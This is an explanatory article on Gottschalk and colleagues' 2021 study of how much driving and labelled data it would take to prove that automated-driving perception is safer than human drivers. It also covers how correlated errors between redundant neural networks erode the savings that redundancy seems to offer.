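# Hanno Gottschalk on testing whether automated driving perception is better than human

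## The safety goal and the data a direct test would need

In automated driving, a computer steers, brakes and accelerates in place of a person for all or part of a journey. To do this, the computer needs a description of the road and the people and objects on it. The perception system produces this description from the raw output of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light). Deep neural networks now do much of this work. In semantic segmentation, for example, a network assigns every pixel of a camera image to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. If the network misses a pedestrian, the car may not brake for them, even if its brakes work well.

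Advertising for automated driving often promises that it will be safer than human driving. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated…* (2021), Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic asked how much data it would take to prove this, and whether putting several perception systems into one car would reduce that amount. Hanno Gottschalk is a mathematician who worked on stochastics, the mathematics of chance, at the University of Wuppertal from 2011 to 2023. Since April 2023 he has been a professor at TU Berlin, where he mainly studies the errors of AI perception systems, according to *Hanno Gottschalk (TU Berlin) on Automated Driving Using AI*, a profile by MATH+, the Berlin mathematics centre to which he belongs.

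The paper came out as a preprint in December 2021 and then as a chapter of Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben's *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving* (2022), an open-access Springer volume. Its funding came through "Safe AI for Automated Driving", a German project supported by the economics ministry. The project's 24 partners from industry and research worked on a safety argument for AI-based perception, so the paper's doubts came from within that effort.

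The safety goal comes from an ethics commission that the German transport minister appointed. It first met in September 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, and its fourteen members included a Catholic auxiliary bishop, the president of the automobile club ADAC and executives of Daimler and Volkswagen. The transport ministry (BMVI) published the commission's twenty rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Under the second rule, licensing an automated system is justifiable only if the system promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", a condition called the positive risk balance. Under the third rule, risks that technology cannot remove are acceptable as long as the balance stays positive.

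The commission wanted less harm but did not say how much less, or whether to count deaths, injuries or damage to cars. The word "promises" might even allow for expert judgement. Gottschalk and his co-authors chose a strict reading. They counted deaths and asked what it would take to show the positive balance from data, without untested assumptions.

### Kilometres without a death

The direct test is to drive the car a long way, count the fatal accidents, and check whether the count is too low to be luck. What counts as too low depends on two numbers. The tolerated failure probability, p_tol, is the highest probability of a fatal accident per kilometre that the safety goal allows. The significance level, α, is the risk the tester accepts of passing a car that misses the goal.

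Suppose a car sits exactly at the limit, so that every kilometre brings a fatal accident with probability p_tol. Its chance of completing one kilometre without such an accident is 1 − p_tol, and its chance of completing N kilometres in a row is (1 − p_tol)^N. The tester needs an N large enough to push that chance down to α. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is tiny, gives the distance for a test drive in which nobody dies:

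N ≥ −ln(α) / p_tol

At α = 5% the numerator is very nearly 3, so the car has to cover about three times the average distance between fatal accidents at the tolerated rate. Reliability engineers use this old formula to demonstrate product lifetimes, and it also appears in safety standards.

For the human benchmark, Gottschalk and colleagues used official German statistics for 2019, the last year before the pandemic. That year 3,046 people died on German roads, which is 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres driven, or one per 250 million. Just to show at α = 5% that it is no worse than this, an automated car would have to drive about 749 million kilometres without a death. The human rate on motorways alone was 1.1 deaths per billion kilometres, so a car that drives only there would need about 2.7 billion kilometres without a death.

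The required distance is shortest, at 749 million kilometres, when there are no deaths. The general version of the test allows for accidents, and the distance rises to about 1.19 billion kilometres with one death and about 1.57 billion with two. A car twice as safe as human drivers would still average 1.5 fatal accidents over 749 million kilometres, so it would have only a 22% chance of passing the test that allows no deaths. Even a car ten times as safe would fail that test about one time in four.

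The best-known earlier calculation, by Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, takes this difficulty into account. *Driving to safety* starts from the US rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The zero-failure formula then gives 275 million miles (443 million kilometres), which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover in about 12.5 years. If the car really is 20% safer than human drivers, an 80% chance of detecting this at 95% confidence requires more than 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the same fleet. For a car only 5% safer, it requires 215 billion miles. Recalculation confirms these figures.

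The German distance is 1.7 times the American one solely because Germany had fewer deaths per billion kilometres, 4.0 in 2019 against about 6.8 in the US in 2013. The safer human drivers are, the farther an automated vehicle must drive to show that it is at least as safe. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) had already reported a calculation by Smith that required 300 million miles without a fatal crash, at 99% confidence. Smith's benchmark was one vehicle in a fatal crash per 65 million miles, whereas Kalra and Paddock's rate amounts to one death per 92 million. Counting deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes changes the required distance by about 40%.

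All these versions treat the car's accident probability as fixed for the whole drive, which is probably their weakest point. Kalra and Paddock noted that developers will improve the car as testing exposes its faults, so the car will change during the test. Human driving also changes. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. In a message to a specialists' mailing list, the safety engineer Phil Koopman went further, writing that every software update, perhaps one a week, may invalidate the experience gathered before it, and so may every change in the car's surroundings (Koopman 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). On the strictest view, the count would return to zero with each update. A tester who wants to keep counting the earlier kilometres has to argue that the update did no harm, which brings back the kind of assumption a direct test was supposed to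 avoid.

Gottschalk and his co-authors kept the fixed probability but required automated driving to be safer than human driving. They assumed that people will expect a robot to fail 10 to 100 times less often than they would tolerate in themselves. They also allotted perception only a tenth to a half of the remaining risk, since other faults in the vehicle can also kill. At the least strict end of both ranges, p_tol drops to a twentieth of the human rate, or one death in 5 billion kilometres, and the required distance rises to about 15 billion kilometres.

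The ethics commission asked only for a reduction in harm, not for this extra factor of twenty. The authors say they have no deeper ethical or scientific justification for the safety margin, and they call for public debate about it. Their only comparison is with lightning, a risk that people commonly accept. A hundredfold improvement would still leave about 30 deaths a year on German roads, compared with roughly 4 from lightning.

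### From kilometres to labelled frames and euros

The same statistics imply that German traffic as a whole covers fifteen billion kilometres in about a week, so at the lower end, distance alone does not make the test infeasible. The test is expensive because the data must be labelled.

A labelled frame is a camera image that someone has annotated with the correct answer, so that a tester can score the perception system against it. A camera takes 20 to 30 images a second, and most are nearly identical to the one before. Gottschalk and colleagues reasoned that two images taken within one metre of driving are probably too similar to count separately, but that little similarity remains after ten metres. They therefore assumed one labelled frame for every one to ten metres.

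They considered reducing the labelling cost further by leaving the many frames that show no other road user unlabelled. They decided against it because fatal accidents with driving automation have begun in scenes that a person would have thought harmless, and they cite a US investigation of a sport utility vehicle that hit a crash attenuator, the cushion in front of a barrier. Skipping "harmless" frames assumes that one can tell which frames are harmless. They leave open the possibility that somebody may yet develop a reliable way to do this.

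The table sets out their calculation. The last column shows how far each input stretches the range between the best and the worst case.

| Input | Best case | Worst case | Basis | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance per death, human drivers | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km | Official statistics; the tenfold upper value is ad hoc | 10 |
| Distance per labelled frame | 10 m | 1 m | Ad hoc | 10 |
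| Statistical factor, −ln(α) | 3.0 (α = 5%) | 9.2 (α = 0.01%) | Formula; α is a choice | 3 |
| Safety margin over human drivers | 10 | 100 | Ad hoc | 10 |
| Share of the risk left to perception | 1/2 | 1/10 | Ad hoc | 5 |
| **Labelled frames** | **1.5 × 10^12** | **2.3 × 10^16** | | **about 15,000** |
| Labelling time per frame | 5 min | 90 min | Published study, partly ad hoc | 18 |
| Hourly wage | €9.19 | €15 | German minimum wage 2019; upper value ad hoc | 1.6 |
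| **Cost** | **€1.16 × 10^12** | **€5.18 × 10^17** | | **about 450,000** |

Only the death rate and the minimum wage are official figures. The labelling times draw on a study of crowd-workers who annotate images for carmakers. Drawing boxes around the objects takes a few minutes, while a full pixel-by-pixel segmentation takes 90. The authors describe nearly everything else as ad hoc. Three of these guesses each change the number of frames by a factor of ten: the upper value for the human benchmark, the spacing of the frames, and the safety margin. Labelling time has the largest effect on the cost. The choice of α changes the result only threefold, although it looks like the central technical question.

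The estimated cost of annotation runs from 10^12 to 10^17 euros, a range too wide to be much use as an estimate. The argument rests on the lower end. Even when every uncertain input takes its more favourable value, annotation would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019. The work would take about 125 billion hours, or more than 60 million people annotating full time for a year. The upper end is nearly 150,000 times the German economy, but its exact size matters little to the argument. The paper's running text gives it as 51,800 trillion euros, while its table gives ten times as much. Multiplying the number of frames by the price per frame confirms the table, though the version in Fingscheidt and colleagues still prints both figures.

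The lower end would fall if labels became much cheaper. One route mentioned in the paper is to have a stronger neural network produce the reference answers while people check only a moderate sample. At a thousandth of the price per frame, the best case would cost a little over a billion euros, which a large carmaker could afford. But the test would no longer be free of assumptions, because it would depend on the labelling network not making the same mistakes as the network under test.

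Counting deaths takes no labels, since anyone can establish whether a car has killed somebody. Labels become necessary when the tester wants to examine perception by itself, on recordings, before trusting it with a vehicle. The tester is then studying errors in images instead of deaths on the road, and most errors in single images kill nobody. The paper converts the distance that a death count would require into a number of frames, but it gives no rule for deciding which errors in those frames would have been fatal.

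A tester could instead measure the error rate per frame, which is far higher than the death rate and so needs far less data, and then model how errors lead to accidents. But that model would add an assumption, which the authors had set out to avoid. The euro figures are therefore probably best read as the cost of one particular test, in which people annotate the whole drive. The kilometre figures do not depend on annotation, and they apply equally to a fleet of driverless cars already in service.

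The paper also mentions a much cheaper variant, counting injuries instead of deaths. German roads had 509 injuries for every 4 deaths in 2019, so the test would need about 127 times less data. Showing that a system matches human drivers would then take about 6 million kilometres, and the best-case labelling cost would drop to around 9 billion euros. Kalra and Paddock found much the same in the American figures, where 3.9 million miles without an injury are enough for the zero-failure test.

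Measuring injuries goes some way towards the commission's goal, because injuries are harm too, but it does not settle whether automated driving reduces deaths. A car could prevent many minor collisions and still fail in the rare situations that cause deaths, and a low injury count would not reveal that failure. The benchmark is also less reliable, because many injuries are never officially recorded. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that about a quarter go unrecorded in the United States.

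Gottschalk and colleagues concluded that direct, assumption-free evidence about deaths was largely infeasible with the technology of their day. Berk (2018) had already used the term "approval trap" for this problem, in which demonstrating safety takes more testing than anyone can carry out. The conclusion leaves open how well the cars actually drive. Gottschalk and colleagues believe that AI could come to drive better than people, at least in the long run, but they do not think the belief of "technology-loving experts" should count as evidence. They do accept indirect arguments if someone checks the assumptions behind them. The one they examined is redundancy, in which several perception channels do the same task in parallel and each has to pass only a much easier test.

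## What redundancy saves, and what correlated errors cost

Take a car with two subsystems, one working from cameras and the other from radar, which brakes if either of them detects an obstacle. Its perception fails only when both subsystems miss the obstacle, which is a joint failure. If each subsystem fails in a given kilometre with probability p_sub, and the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails, a joint failure has probability p_sub × p_sub. To meet the safety goal, each subsystem then needs only

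p_sub ≤ √p_tol

The saving arises because the square root of a very small number is much larger than the number itself. In the best case of the direct test, p_tol is 2 × 10^-10 per kilometre, or one fatal accident in 5 billion kilometres. Its square root is 1.4 × 10^-5, or one failure in about 71,000 kilometres. Because running two tests increases the chance of error, Gottschalk and colleagues split the 5% significance level equally between them. At 2.5% each, the zero-failure formula requires each subsystem to complete about 261,000 kilometres without a failure. Two separate drives total 522,000 kilometres, about 28,700 times less than the 15 billion of the direct test. The number of labelled frames drops from 1.5 trillion to 52 million. Recalculated at the cheapest rate, annotating them would cost about 40 million euros instead of 1.16 trillion.

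With three independent subsystems, any one of which can trigger the brakes, the square root becomes a cube root, and each subsystem is allowed to fail once in about 1,700 kilometres. The paper gives a total of 1.54 million labelled frames for all three, which it describes as "almost realizable". This total leaves out the correction for multiple tests that the paper applies to two subsystems. With the correction, recalculation gives 7,000 kilometres per subsystem and 2.1 million frames in all.

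The omission does little harm, because the correction is not strictly necessary. The car passes only if every subsystem passes, and a car that misses the goal must contain at least one subsystem that fails too often. That subsystem has at most a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, regardless of how the others perform. A tester could therefore test each subsystem at the full 5% level, and two subsystems would need 212,000 kilometres each.

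Gottschalk and colleagues point out that when any one subsystem can trigger the brakes, each added subsystem brings its own false alarms, so the car brakes more often for things that are not there. A majority vote among three subsystems suppresses most false alarms, but the system then fails if any two fail together. There are three such pairs, so the probability of failure is about 3 × p_sub². Recalculating with this formula gives about 500,000 kilometres of testing per subsystem, which is still a tiny fraction of 15 billion.

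### Building on independence

Engineers were using this arithmetic before the paper appeared. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) describe the approach of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Their goal is one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers. They consider testing this directly hopeless because it would take about 30 billion miles of driving.

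For sensing, however, they put the necessary data at around 100,000 hours. They want at least two independent subsystems to detect every object, and they expect recorded data to be enough for the test, since the way a car drives has little effect on how well it detects objects. The square-root rule gives the same order of magnitude, since the square root of 10^-9 corresponds to one failure in about 32,000 hours, and three times that is 95,000 hours. The reduction from a billion hours depends on the two subsystems being independent.

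In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (2017), Berk, Kroll and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and Audi modelled three identical lidar or radar sensors that take a majority vote, and accounted for some dependence between their errors. The system may commit one safety-relevant error in 10 million hours. Showing this would take 19.2 million hours of error-free driving with a single sensor, but only 40 hours with three independent sensors. If a second sensor shares one in 10,000 of the first sensor's errors, the test would take 5,900 hours, which a carmaker can still manage.

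A year later Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, applied the same idea to a goal of one error in a billion hours. If the sensors' errors are independent, about 1,000 hours of testing per sensor can replace a direct test of 2 billion hours. They expected errors in radar, cameras and lidar to be only weakly dependent because these sensors rely on different physical principles. That is a plausible reason but not a measurement, and they called for research into the actual dependence. They also warned that redundancy can be lost, for example when a camera works poorly at night or dirt covers a lidar.

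The main difficulty is that someone still has to demonstrate that the dependence is weak. The 2017 paper had already acknowledged this and said that doing so would probably take a larger test.

### When one failure makes another more likely

Without independence, the probability of a joint failure has a second term, the covariance, which measures how much more often the subsystems fail together than chance alone would produce. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the error correlation, ρ. The failures of one subsystem have a standard deviation of √(p_sub(1 − p_sub)), so for two equally reliable subsystems the covariance is ρ × p_sub(1 − p_sub). As 1 − p_sub is practically 1, this leaves

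p_system ≈ ρ·p_sub + p_sub²

Dividing the probability that both subsystems fail by p_sub gives the chance that the second fails when the first has failed, which is about ρ + p_sub. When failures are rare, p_sub adds little, so ρ is roughly the fraction of one subsystem's failures in which the other also fails.

Suppose this share is one in a hundred (ρ = 0.01). Two subsystems that each fail once in 71,000 kilometres then fail together about once in 7 million kilometres, instead of once in 5 billion. If every joint failure causes a fatal accident, that is 35 times the human rate. To meet the goal, each subsystem may fail only once in 50 million kilometres. The saving over the direct test is then a factor of 1/ρ, or 100, which falls to about 41 when the tester splits the significance level and drives separately for each subsystem.

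The table shows this for the best case, with separate drives and 2.5% for each subsystem. The rows for 0 and 0.01 match the paper's frame counts, and the others are new calculations from its formula.

| Error correlation ρ | One subsystem may fail once in | Test distance, both subsystems | Saving over the direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71,000 km | 522,000 km | 28,700 times |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 km | 738,000 km | 20,300 times |
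| 0.0001 | 510,000 km | 3.8 million km | 4,000 times |
| 0.001 | 5 million km | 37 million km | 410 times |
| 0.01 | 50 million km | 369 million km | 41 times |
| 0.1 | 500 million km | 3.7 billion km | 4 times |
| 0.4 | 2 billion km | 14.8 billion km | none |

Most of the saving remains only if ρ is about as small as p_sub, so that the second subsystem shares only one in 71,000 of the first one's failures. At ρ = 0.4 there is no saving left. Testing both subsystems on the same drive would halve the distances, and some saving would then remain up to about ρ = 0.8. Gottschalk and colleagues remark that correlations even as low as 0.01 are rare in nature, and the correlations they measured between neural networks were at least ten times higher.

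Adding a third subsystem raises the uncorrected saving only from a hundredfold to a thousandfold. The paper uses a correlation of 0.01 both between the first two subsystems and between their joint failures and the failures of the third. These values imply that the third subsystem fails in one out of ten cases in which the other two have both failed. With corrections, the best case requires 6.1 billion labelled frames. The paper gives 5.04 billion because the correction factors for its best and worst cases are swapped.

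### Why low correlation is expensive to prove

A tester might hope to establish a low correlation once and then rely on the short subsystem tests. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated what this would cost under ideal conditions, in which the true correlation is zero and the sample also shows exactly zero. They used Fisher's transformation, ½ ln((1 + ρ̂)/(1 − ρ̂)), where ρ̂ is the correlation in the sample. It turns the estimate into a quantity with approximately normal errors and a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 3) after N trials. The margin of error on ρ is therefore about z/√N, where z depends on the chosen confidence. This margin has to be no wider than √p_tol, which gives

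N ≈ z² / p_tol

Squaring cancels the square root, so the required distance is again about as long as in the direct test. The paper's formula is two-sided, but its values for z², from 2.7 to 13.8, are for a one-sided test. The two-sided values are 3.8 and 15.1. Using them raises the best-case distance from 13.5 billion to 19 billion kilometres. Both figures are close to the direct test's 15 billion.

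The normal approximation is rough here, since two independent subsystems at the limit would produce only about three joint failures over such a distance. Simple counting gives the same result. The tester collects failures of the first subsystem and checks whether the second failed at the same moment. To show that no more than one in 71,000 of these failures is shared, the tester needs about three times 71,000, or 212,000 failures, with none shared. The first subsystem fails once in 71,000 kilometres, so collecting them takes 15 billion kilometres.

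Accepting a higher correlation does not help either. About 300 failures are enough to show that ρ is at most 0.01, but at that correlation each subsystem may fail only once in 50 million kilometres, so the test still takes 15 billion kilometres. In general, the tester needs 3/ρ failures at intervals of ρ/p_tol kilometres, so ρ cancels out. For any target correlation, the tester has to drive 3/p_tol kilometres without a joint failure, which is the same as the direct test.

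Butler and Finelli examined the same problem for software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered three programs that separate teams write to the same specification and that vote on every output. If each program errs once in a million executions and the errors are independent, the chance of two or more erring together is about 3 in a trillion. At one execution a second, that is roughly one system failure in 100 million hours. Without independence, the probability of failure in any hour could lie anywhere between zero and about 1%. The system fails whenever two programs fail together, so it is safe only if every pair has an extremely low joint failure rate. The only apparent way to check this was to measure it, which led Butler and Finelli back to "the original life-testing problem".

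They also showed how easily a tester could be misled. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. A tester who took this as proof that the programs fail independently would estimate the joint failure rate at one in 10 billion hours, a thousand times too low.

Butler and Finelli accepted that physical hardware failures could be treated as independent, since separate housings and power supplies give a reason to assume so. They saw no comparable reason to assume independence for programming errors, which come from human reasoning. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, likewise objected that the usual redundancy calculations leave out design faults. They found that even testing, reliability models and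 good engineering practice combined could not validate the dependability levels required for aircraft and railways. A neural network that has learned to overlook some kind of pedestrian resembles a faulty design more than a broken part, because every car with that network has the same weakness.

Neither paper rules out another route. Butler and Finelli accepted that there might be a way to express joint failures through quantities that moderate testing can measure. One candidate is to pair a complex channel with one so simple that engineers can argue it has no faults. The chance of a joint failure is then at most the complex channel's failure probability times the probability that the simple one has a fault. This may work for a shutdown switch but is unlikely to work for a sensor that has to recognise people in fog.

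### Which results depend on the model

The large savings at the top of the table depend on the length of one trial. With one trial per kilometre, two failures count as joint if both occur anywhere in the same kilometre. If the tester instead counts each frame as a trial, with frames ten metres apart, each kilometre contains 100 trials. Then p_tol per trial is 100 times smaller, but its square root is only ten times smaller, so each subsystem needs only ten times as many trials. The required distance per subsystem therefore falls from 261,000 kilometres to 26,000, with no change to the car or the road.

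The same effect is much of the reason Berk and colleagues calculated a test of only 40 hours in 2017. They treated each measurement cycle of a twentieth of a second as a trial. With one-hour trials, the same three sensors would need about 10,500 hours of testing. Short trials make joint failures look rarer because the failures have to coincide more exactly. But if low sun blinds a camera for three seconds, the radar has 60 cycles in which to fail as well. A sensible trial probably lasts about as long as a car can be blind before it crashes, and the 2018 paper used half a second.

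The discouraging results do not depend on the length chosen for a trial. For a given ρ, the term ρ·p_sub is proportional to p_sub, so the trial length cancels once this term dominates. It also cancels from the distance needed to prove a low correlation, which stays at about 15 billion kilometres.

A second simplification makes the task look harder than it is. The model treats every joint failure as a fatal accident, although most perception errors are harmless. In *Safer Than Perception* (2024), Fränzle and Hein analysed a car that must decide whether to swerve around an obstacle into the oncoming lane. The car needs to detect only part of the obstacle to know that it must swerve, and mistaking a rubbish bin for debris does not matter. But when the car checks that the oncoming lane is free, missing a single motorcycle can be fatal. They propose rewriting the conditions for such decisions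 so that single errors have less effect.

If only one joint failure in a thousand killed someone, the safety goal would allow one joint failure every 5 million kilometres. The direct test for joint failures would shrink to 15 million kilometres and about 1.2 billion euros of labelling. Two independent subsystems would need only 8,200 kilometres of testing each. A large manufacturer could then afford the direct test and would not need to prove that the subsystems are independent. But it would have to justify the one-in-a-thousand figure, which requires the kind of accident model that the direct test was meant to avoid.

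### Producing failures on purpose

Testers would drive most of the 15 billion kilometres waiting for one subsystem to fail. If a tester could provoke a failure in every kilometre, the 212,000 failures would take 212,000 kilometres, and proving independence would require no more driving than testing a subsystem. Spray, dirt and glare make sensors fail more often. Berk and colleagues described a method of this kind in 2018. Engineers measure on a proving ground how perception depends on rain, temperature and light, then weight the results by how often these conditions occur in traffic. This takes less driving, but engineers must already know the important influences and be able to measure them, and the method captures combinations of influences only to a limited extent.

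Not knowing all the causes of failure is a serious problem when the permitted share of joint failures is so small. Suppose that one in 71,000 camera failures comes from an unusual reflection that always makes the radar fail too. That cause alone would account for all the joint failures permitted. A tester who provokes 212,000 failures with glare, dirt and darkness, but never with that reflection, will find no joint failures and wrongly conclude that the subsystems are independent. To avoid this mistake, the tester's list of causes would have to include events that occur once in 5 billion kilometres.

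Cars already on the road are another cheap source of data on sensor errors. When the camera reports a pedestrian and the radar does not, one of them is wrong, and the car can record the disagreement without any labelling, but it has no disagreement to record when both miss the pedestrian. Berk and colleagues' statistical method estimates each sensor's error rate from the pattern of agreement and disagreement in fleet data, without reference answers. They say it gives correct results only if its model adequately describes the dependence between the sensors, so the method cannot establish independence by itself.

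Developers can also remove shared causes as they find them, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini explain that frequent faults show up first, leaving the rare ones. In the command-and-control system they analysed, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data from large programs in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

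Provoked failures are much more useful for disproving independence. If the second subsystem shares 30 of the first hundred failures, and those failures resemble the ones that occur in traffic, then ρ is near 0.3 and redundancy will save very little testing. Butler and Finelli likewise found that software experiments can show that an assumption of independence is wrong but cannot confirm it at the reliability that life-critical systems need. Experiments with neural networks that fail often are therefore an easy first check on whether the square-root reduction in testing applies to a redundant design.

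## How often redundant networks fail together

Gottschalk and colleagues ran this check on image classifiers, which assign each whole image to a class. This is much simpler than finding pedestrians in traffic, and failure is easy to define as an output that differs from the label. The networks were small, most with only two layers of learned filters and a final layer that picks the class.

### Pairs of networks

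Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks on two standard image collections. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, of which they used only the 26 letters. CIFAR10 contains small colour photographs of animals and machines in ten classes. They varied three things that might make the two networks' errors differ: the training images, the architecture (one network had a third filter layer) and the method of setting the random starting weights. They trained each of the eight combinations ten times.

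Only training the networks on separate images clearly lowered the correlation ρ between their errors, from 0.71 to about 0.58 on letters and from about 0.74 to 0.65 on photographs. Changing the architecture or the starting weights moved ρ by no more than about 0.01. Statistical tests rejected the hypothesis of independent errors for every combination.

These networks fail so often that ρ alone understates the share of failures they have in common. When both fail at the same rate p, each shares exactly ρ + (1 − ρ)·p of its failures with the other. On letters, the networks with separate training images each failed on about 10% of the test images, so each shared about 62% of its failures with the other, compared with 10% if they had been independent.

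Accuracy was also lower when the networks trained on separate images, falling from 91% to 90% on letters and from 72% to 66% on photographs. This is odd because, according to the paper, every network trained on half of the images, and a network's accuracy should not depend on which half its partner received. If the networks with separate images actually had fewer images each, their additional errors may explain part of the drop in ρ.

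The networks may fail together because some images are hard for any network. To test this, the authors sorted the images into eight equal groups by the two networks' combined entropy, a measure of how unsure they were. A classifier gives every class a probability, and the entropy is low when one class receives nearly all the probability. If difficulty were the only shared cause, and entropy measured it well, ρ would be close to zero within each group. Instead it was close to 1 where the networks were most confident, and still about 0.25 where they were least sure, even with separate training images.

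A car can slow down when its networks are unsure, but a confident error gives no warning, and the networks shared almost all of their confident errors. Confident networks make few errors, however, so the correlations near 1 are probably based on few images, some of which may be mislabeled.

### Training against shared errors

Varying the networks did not make them independent, so the researchers tried to train them to be independent. They added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. Whenever one network gets an image wrong, the penalty grows with the probability that the other network gives to the same wrong answer. A weight, λ, sets how much the penalty counts.

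On letters, a mild penalty (λ = 7.5) lowered ρ to about 0.5. When the two networks' probabilities were added together, the penalty raised the pair's accuracy by almost one percentage point from 93.5%, removing roughly one in seven of its errors. The penalty worked best where the networks were already unsure. In the least confident group, ρ fell from 0.44 to 0.07, while in the five most confident groups it stayed at 0.9 or above. A very strong penalty (λ = 200) brought the overall ρ below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

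In a further experiment on letters, five networks trained together with λ = 100 had a mean ρ between pairs of 0.43, averaged over 30 runs, compared with 0.67 for five networks trained separately. Yet the share of letters that all five got wrong rose from 4% to 7%. One network still reached 91% accuracy, but the worst dropped to 39%. A network can lower its correlation with the others by making additional errors of its own, which does not improve safety. Another penalty, aimed directly at the correlation, made ρ negative but improved the group's results less than the first penalty did. To make a car safer, a developer therefore has to reduce the rate of joint failures, and a lower ρ is useful only if the subsystems remain accurate.

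### Five networks and five views

Five networks can also be compared with a k-out-of-n system, which works as long as at least k of its n subsystems work. Engineers use such systems to balance missed objects against false alarms. If each of five independent networks is right with probability q, the chance that at least k are right is the sum of C(5, j)·q^j·(1 − q)^(5−j) over j from k to 5, where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j networks out of five.

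The second set of five networks used three-dimensional digits as stand-ins for objects that several sensors observe. Each digit was rotated to five fixed angles, and each view was flattened into an image. Each network received only its own view. The table compares separately trained networks with the values expected if the networks failed independently.

| Networks that must be right | Letters, if independent | Letters, measured | 3D digits, if independent | 3D digits, measured |
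|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 99.9998% | 96% | 99.9% | 97% |
| At least 2 | 99.98% | 94% | 98% | 92% |
| At least 3 | 99.6% | 92% | 90% | 82% |
| At least 4 | 95% | 90% | 63% | 65% |
| All 5 | 68% | 85% | 24% | 39% |

This report recalculates the independent values for letters from the paper's formula, using the paper's accuracy of 92.45%. The paper prints 96%, 72% and 32% for the last three rows, which do not follow from its formula. With those values, the real networks appear to do better than independent ones when four of five must be right, but the real networks actually do worse. Shared errors help only when all five must be right, because the failures then fall on fewer letters. The paper's column for the digits is correct.

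All five networks failed together on about 4% of letters. If their failures had been independent, the rate would have been 2.5 in a million. A single network failed on about 9%, so even a perfect method of picking the right answer from the five would only have roughly halved the errors. A majority vote was hardly better than one network.

Different views helped more, with a mean ρ of only 0.24 for the digits. Single networks failed on about a quarter of the digits, while all five failed together on 3%. That is an eightfold improvement, but still about 30 times the 0.1% expected if the failures were independent. Penalizing shared errors did not help further here. Based on the lowest correlations in all their experiments, Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that the amount of test data could be reduced by at most a factor of ten.

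### Do rare failures also coincide?

The paper describes these results as preliminary and says they do not apply directly to physically different sensors such as cameras, lidar and radar. The use of handwriting also raises doubt, because a vertical stroke may be a capital I or a small l. If the label gives the wrong one, all good networks are counted as failing together.

This can explain only part of the correlation. Even if the 4% of letters that all five networks got wrong were all unreadable or mislabelled, removing them would leave a ρ of about 0.4 among the remaining letters, based on a recalculation from the paper's averages. Images that no network can read also matter on the road, because they may still contain a pedestrian.

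The failure rates are a more serious limitation. The networks failed on between 8% and 34% of their images, whereas a car's subsystem must fail no more than about once in 71,000 kilometres, even if failures are independent. These experiments can't show how correlated such rare failures would be. The correlation might be lower, because developers find and remove common causes, or higher, if better training removes each network's individual errors first and leaves the shared ones.

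An old software experiment shows that programs can fail together even when each rarely fails. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, each to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The experimenters told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

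Six of the programs never failed, and on average a program failed on 0.07% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from California failed on all 323 of them. By chance, these two would probably not have failed together even once.

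Some of the shared faults came from the same mistake in reasoning. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds. Others considered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and that ordinary testing may catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. If the same holds for neural networks, the failures that remain after long development would be more strongly correlated than the early ones.

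Redundancy was still worthwhile. A recalculation from their tables shows that an average pair of programs failed together 54 times less often than a single program failed alone. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been about 1,900.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one application and might not extend to others. The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. Supporters of letting such programs vote attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed their work. Large modern networks also share failures, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports for 38 language models on ten sets of test questions.

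### Cameras and lidar on real roads

The closest measurement for real car sensors comes from Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. For each of 187,544 labelled objects, they recorded which detectors found it. The last two columns of the table are new calculations from their figures.

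| Distance from the car | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
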